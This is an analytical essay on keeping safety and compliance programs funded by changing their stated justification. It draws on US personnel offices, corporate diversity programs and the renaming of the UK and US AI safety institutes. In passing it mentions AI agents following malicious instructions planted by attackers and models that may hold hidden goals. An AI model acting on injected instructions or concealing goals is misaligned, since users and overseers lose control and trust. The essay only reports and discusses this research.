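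## Changing the stated reason to keep the work

The head of a program about to lose its funding can look for another donor or give the existing one a different reason to pay. The second option, relabelling, is quick and takes little effort, since it may require only a new name and a rewritten budget request. It works if the funder accepts the new reason and the existing work serves it well enough.

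The best-studied example comes from American personnel departments and has nothing to do with AI.

### Offices that outlasted enforcement

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it, and few employers worried about the law at first. In the early 1970s Congress and the courts strengthened it. Discrimination suits rose from several hundred a year to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade. Congress also passed complicated laws on workplace safety in 1970 and pensions in 1974.

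None of these laws required employers to open new departments. Dobbin and Sutton argue in *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998) that employers opened them because they could not tell what the laws required. Employers hired experts to work this out and to show good faith if somebody sued.

President Reagan took office in 1981 and cut enforcement in all three areas. His administration halved the staff of the agency that oversaw affirmative action, the steps that federal contractors had to take to redress past discrimination. If employers had wanted the new offices only because they feared the government, they should have opened fewer after these cuts.

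Dobbin and Sutton tested this with 279 companies, public bodies and nonprofits in California, New Jersey and Virginia, which reported when they had opened various offices between 1955 and 1985. They estimated the yearly rate at which organizations without an office opened one, allowing for differences such as size, age and unionization. Raising e to the power of a coefficient in their model gives the new rate as a multiple of the rate before the law changed. For personnel offices in the 1970s, for example, the coefficient is 2.09, so the estimated rate was about 8.1 (e^2.09) times the earlier one.

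| Office | Employers with one by the mid-1980s | Rate after the law changed, to 1980 | Rate under Reagan, 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 70% | 8.1 times | 7.8 times |
| Equal employment | 40% | 6.8 times | 4.6 times |
| Benefits | 35% | 3.9 times | 3.9 times |
| Health and safety | Over 30% | 1.7 times (could be chance) | 5.3 times |

These multiples apply to an employer with no legal department or employment lawyer, in a sector such as banking or retail. The rate for equal employment offices fell after 1980, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the fall was real. Offices for dealing with unions, which no major new law had encouraged, showed no general rise in either period. Only a handful of employers closed any given type of office.

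Dobbin and Sutton's explanation is that middle managers had given a new reason for having the offices. Journals that recommended them in 1975 as protection against lawsuits recommended them in 1985 as good management. Antidiscrimination staff said a diverse workforce would bring in new ideas and customers, and safety staff said a safer workplace would make employees more loyal. At one textile company, managers automated production to reduce the cotton dust that causes lung disease, and won over executives by showing that the new machines were more productive.

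Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, follow the antidiscrimination programs up to 1996. They emphasize the specialists employers had hired in the 1970s, who had careers to protect and kept the programs going after enforcement weakened.

The evidence that the offices survived is more direct than the evidence that relabelling caused them to survive. Employers may have kept them because the laws were still in force and a later president might enforce them. Dobbin and Sutton point out that employers' characteristics became much worse predictors of who would open an office, with 15 statistically significant effects in the first period, six in the second and one in the third. They take this to mean that all sorts of employers had come to see the offices as normal. But the third period lasted only five years, which makes any effect harder to detect. Having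 a legal department, for instance, had a slightly larger estimated effect on equal employment offices in 1981–85 than in 1972–80, but only the earlier effect was significant.

Keeping an office also takes few staff. Earlier research had found that the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees. These offices survived more reliably than the work they were meant to do. Dobbin and Sutton report that some employers cut affirmative action programs and raided pension funds once enforcement weakened, even as the number of offices grew. Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, notes that a central finding of this field is that such programs apparently fail.

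### When the law turned against diversity programs

The business case for diversity lasted for decades, but it did much less to protect diversity programs in 2025. That January, President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required affirmative action by federal contractors. Contractors now had to certify that they ran no diversity programs that broke antidiscrimination law, and a false certification could lead to heavy damages.

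Meta had ended its main diversity programs earlier that month and told staff that the legal and policy landscape was changing. Google dropped its hiring targets in February. McDonald's relabelled again, renaming its diversity team the "Global Inclusion Team", but it also gave up its targets for representation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's lawsuits had once frightened employers into opening these offices. In February 2026 the commission went to court to get records on whether Nike had discriminated against white workers.

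Costco shows that the business case could still work. Its board argued that diversity helped the company recruit staff and serve customers, and in January 2025 more than 98% of shareholders' votes were cast against a proposal to report on the risks of its diversity program.

Reagan had made it cheaper for a company to have no diversity program, whereas Trump added to the cost of having one. If a program costs $2 million a year and brings in $3 million through better recruitment, it makes money even when no law requires it. If it also adds $2 million a year in expected legal costs, the company loses $1 million a year by keeping it. A commercial reason can sustain work that the law no longer requires, but it offers little protection against a government that penalizes the work. Anthropic faced a similar problem when its limits on military use cost it federal business.

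### Britain's institute changes its name

Government programs now usually rely on the security justification, that the state needs the work to protect itself. The UK government did so openly in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set up a state body to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, do its own safety research and share what it learned. It would not regulate companies or decide whether they could release a model.

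On February 14, 2025, at a security conference in Munich, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and would work more closely with defence scientists.

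| Area of work | In the 2023 plan | After the rename |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Continued, with closer links to defence and intelligence |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Continued |
| Persuasion by AI | Yes | Continued |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse | Not named | Added |

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for the institute's early tests. However, the institute may have done little of this work, in which case the rename mainly dropped a stated commitment rather than existing work.

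Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, including through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The competition can fund useful research, but that is different from having a government team test the most advanced models for bias.

Loss of control fared much better. It fits the security justification awkwardly because the danger comes from the model, not an enemy. Kyle included it in the same letter by citing a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves". After the rename, a fund for outside researchers still covered alignment and human oversight, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. The institute also published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, although OpenAI had dropped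 that subject from its policy on catastrophic risks two months after the rename.

### Money and staff under the new name

At first the new name brought no extra money. The institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The plan was meant to "maintain current operations", but it cut the annual budget by about 9% before inflation.

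A year later the government added £120 million, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for those four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the spending on grounds of both security and growth, arguing that Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand attacks. Security incidents during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic also helped, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to them. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the increase was due to the new name.

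The same package included £295 million for biosecurity, cyber defence and finding weaknesses in infrastructure. When its work is justified on security grounds, the institute has to compete with projects like these, whose benefits a minister can understand without knowing anything about alignment.

Since the rename, the AI Security Institute has reported having more than 100 technical staff. Its senior researchers included Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who had joined under the old name. Its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The change evidently did not drive out the research leadership, though it may have affected who applied for junior jobs.

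By late 2026 the government was openly worried about losing control of AI. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute's directors had just written to him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

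The institute has kept its team, its resources and most of its tasks through a change of governing party and a further change of prime minister. It never had the authority to delay a release.

### The American institute

The United States changed its institute's purpose more. The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology to address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It was small, receiving up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump revoked the executive order that guided its work.

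In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under its new mandate, the center would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and would still make voluntary agreements with companies. Its stated priorities no longer included individual rights. The center also gained two tasks clearly based on national rivalry: assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

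The technical work continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models, and in September 2025 both described continuing security work with the center. That month the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

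That finding is useful for safety, and it also served the administration's interest in showing that American models were better. A test that embarrassed an American company would serve the same technical purpose but fit the new mandate less well. There is no evidence that the center has suppressed such a result, but its justification gives it less reason to look for one.

Both governments dropped work on fairness or rights and kept work on weapons and cyberattacks. Leaders in both countries had both political and practical reasons for this. Even so, the pattern suggests that relabelling a program protects the work that the new justification covers, and may make the rest easier to cut.

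### Moral and business language

Managers usually relabel safety work in commercial terms because they assume executives respond to money. Dobbin and Sutton quote a sociologist's finding that only productive return counted as a reason in the corporate hierarchy. Research on how employees win support for social causes casts some doubt on this view.

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) compared economic and moral language in employees' appeals to management, using three surveys of people at work and an experiment based on a written scenario. Moral language was more influential, especially when employees tied it to the organization's values or mission. It seemed to work by making managers expect to feel guilty if they refused, rather than by inspiring them to do good.

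Mayer (2016) gave more detail in an earlier talk, *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, which described studies of appeals on subjects such as sustainability, poverty and employee rights. Researchers asked employees which arguments they had used and asked managers how effective the appeals had been. The business case had no effect, and the moral case sometimes had a positive one. The differences were modest, with all the average ratings Mayer plotted lying between 5 and 6, whatever the language and however well it fitted the organization's mission.

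In three studies of how companies explain why they value diversity, the business case worked better with white male managers, while the moral case worked better with women and managers from racial minorities. Neither argument would suit every executive who might decide a safety program's budget.

These results are not a good reason for a safety manager to stop mentioning customers. A manager may rate an appeal as effective and still not pay for a team of 20, and nobody in these studies asked for the authority to delay a product. People who choose moral language may also work for more receptive managers. The experiment avoids this problem, but only by using an invented situation. Wickert and de Bakker point out in *How to create momentum for social change in organizations?* that this kind of research has paid little attention to employees who must convince colleagues with little interest in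 the moral side of an issue. A safety manager may face such colleagues before a launch.

The studies of moral language and of personnel offices also concern different stages of a program. A moral appeal may win a program its first budget by reaching one person's conscience, but when that person leaves, the successor may feel no guilt. The personnel offices lasted through many changes of management, and by then their staff could present them as ordinary good practice. A safety team might therefore do best to start with a moral case that fits the company's mission, then add reasons that a less sympathetic successor would accept.

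Commercial language can fail too. Microsoft's ethics and society team had warned of damage to the brand, and the company still closed it.

### Giving several reasons at once

If any single justification can fail, it seems safer to have more than one. The argument has three steps:

1. Different justifications depend on different beliefs.
2. Those beliefs seldom change at the same time.
3. A program therefore survives more often if any one of several justifications is enough to fund it.

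Suppose the invented chatbot company's leaders have a 30% chance of rejecting any given justification within five years. A team with one justification has a 30% chance of closing. A team with three independent justifications closes only if leaders reject all three, which has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% chance.

The second step may be false. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis, such as a collapse in sales, that makes leaders reject all three justifications together. If no crisis comes, they reject each one separately with a chance of 12.5%. Each justification still fails 30% of the time, but the chance that all three fail is now:

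0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

The two extra justifications have cut the danger by only a third. They protect a team well if people change their minds about one subject, such as the pace of AI progress, but poorly if money runs short.

The third step can fail too, because a justification may support only part of a team. If the reliability case justifies only four of a red team's 12 jobs, losing the catastrophe case still eliminates the other eight. The remaining four people would be those who test for faults that customers notice.

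A further objection is that changing the stated reason changes the program, even if nobody cuts it. Suppose a team that looks for hidden goals in models presents itself as a reliability team. Its new budget holder asks how many customer complaints it has resolved. The team's next two hires are good at resolving complaints, and the test for hidden goals, which has never found anything, is postponed to the following quarter. After three years the team is doing well, but the company no longer has a test for hidden goals. A milder version of this happened at Britain's institute, where the security justification brought in work on fraud and pushed out work on bias.

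Managers can slow the drift by writing down which tests must continue, whatever reason is given for the work, and what share of the team's time those tests need. A later budget holder could still cancel the tests, but would have to do so openly. A law requiring the tests would be harder to undo, but the team can't enact one.

Staff may also object. Someone who took a lower salary to reduce the risk of catastrophe may not want to spend the week on customer complaints, and may doubt a manager who describes the work one way to the team and another way to the finance department. Mayer warned that removing moral language from work has serious downsides. But resignations after a rename are hard to interpret, because people may be leaving over the cuts that came with it.

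Outsiders may also lose trust. After Britain's announcement, the headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, contradicted the minister's assurance that the work would not change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the closer ties with defence, arguing that using advanced AI for national security creates its own security risks. People who care about discrimination had lost a possible ally in government, and good work on cyberattacks would not make up for that.

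Openness reduces some of these problems. A company can tell staff and the public which tests serve customers and satisfy a regulator as well as possibly preventing a disaster, and which serve only to prevent a disaster. This shows the finance department which tests it could most easily cut, but it also lets staff, directors and outside evaluators notice if the company cuts them.
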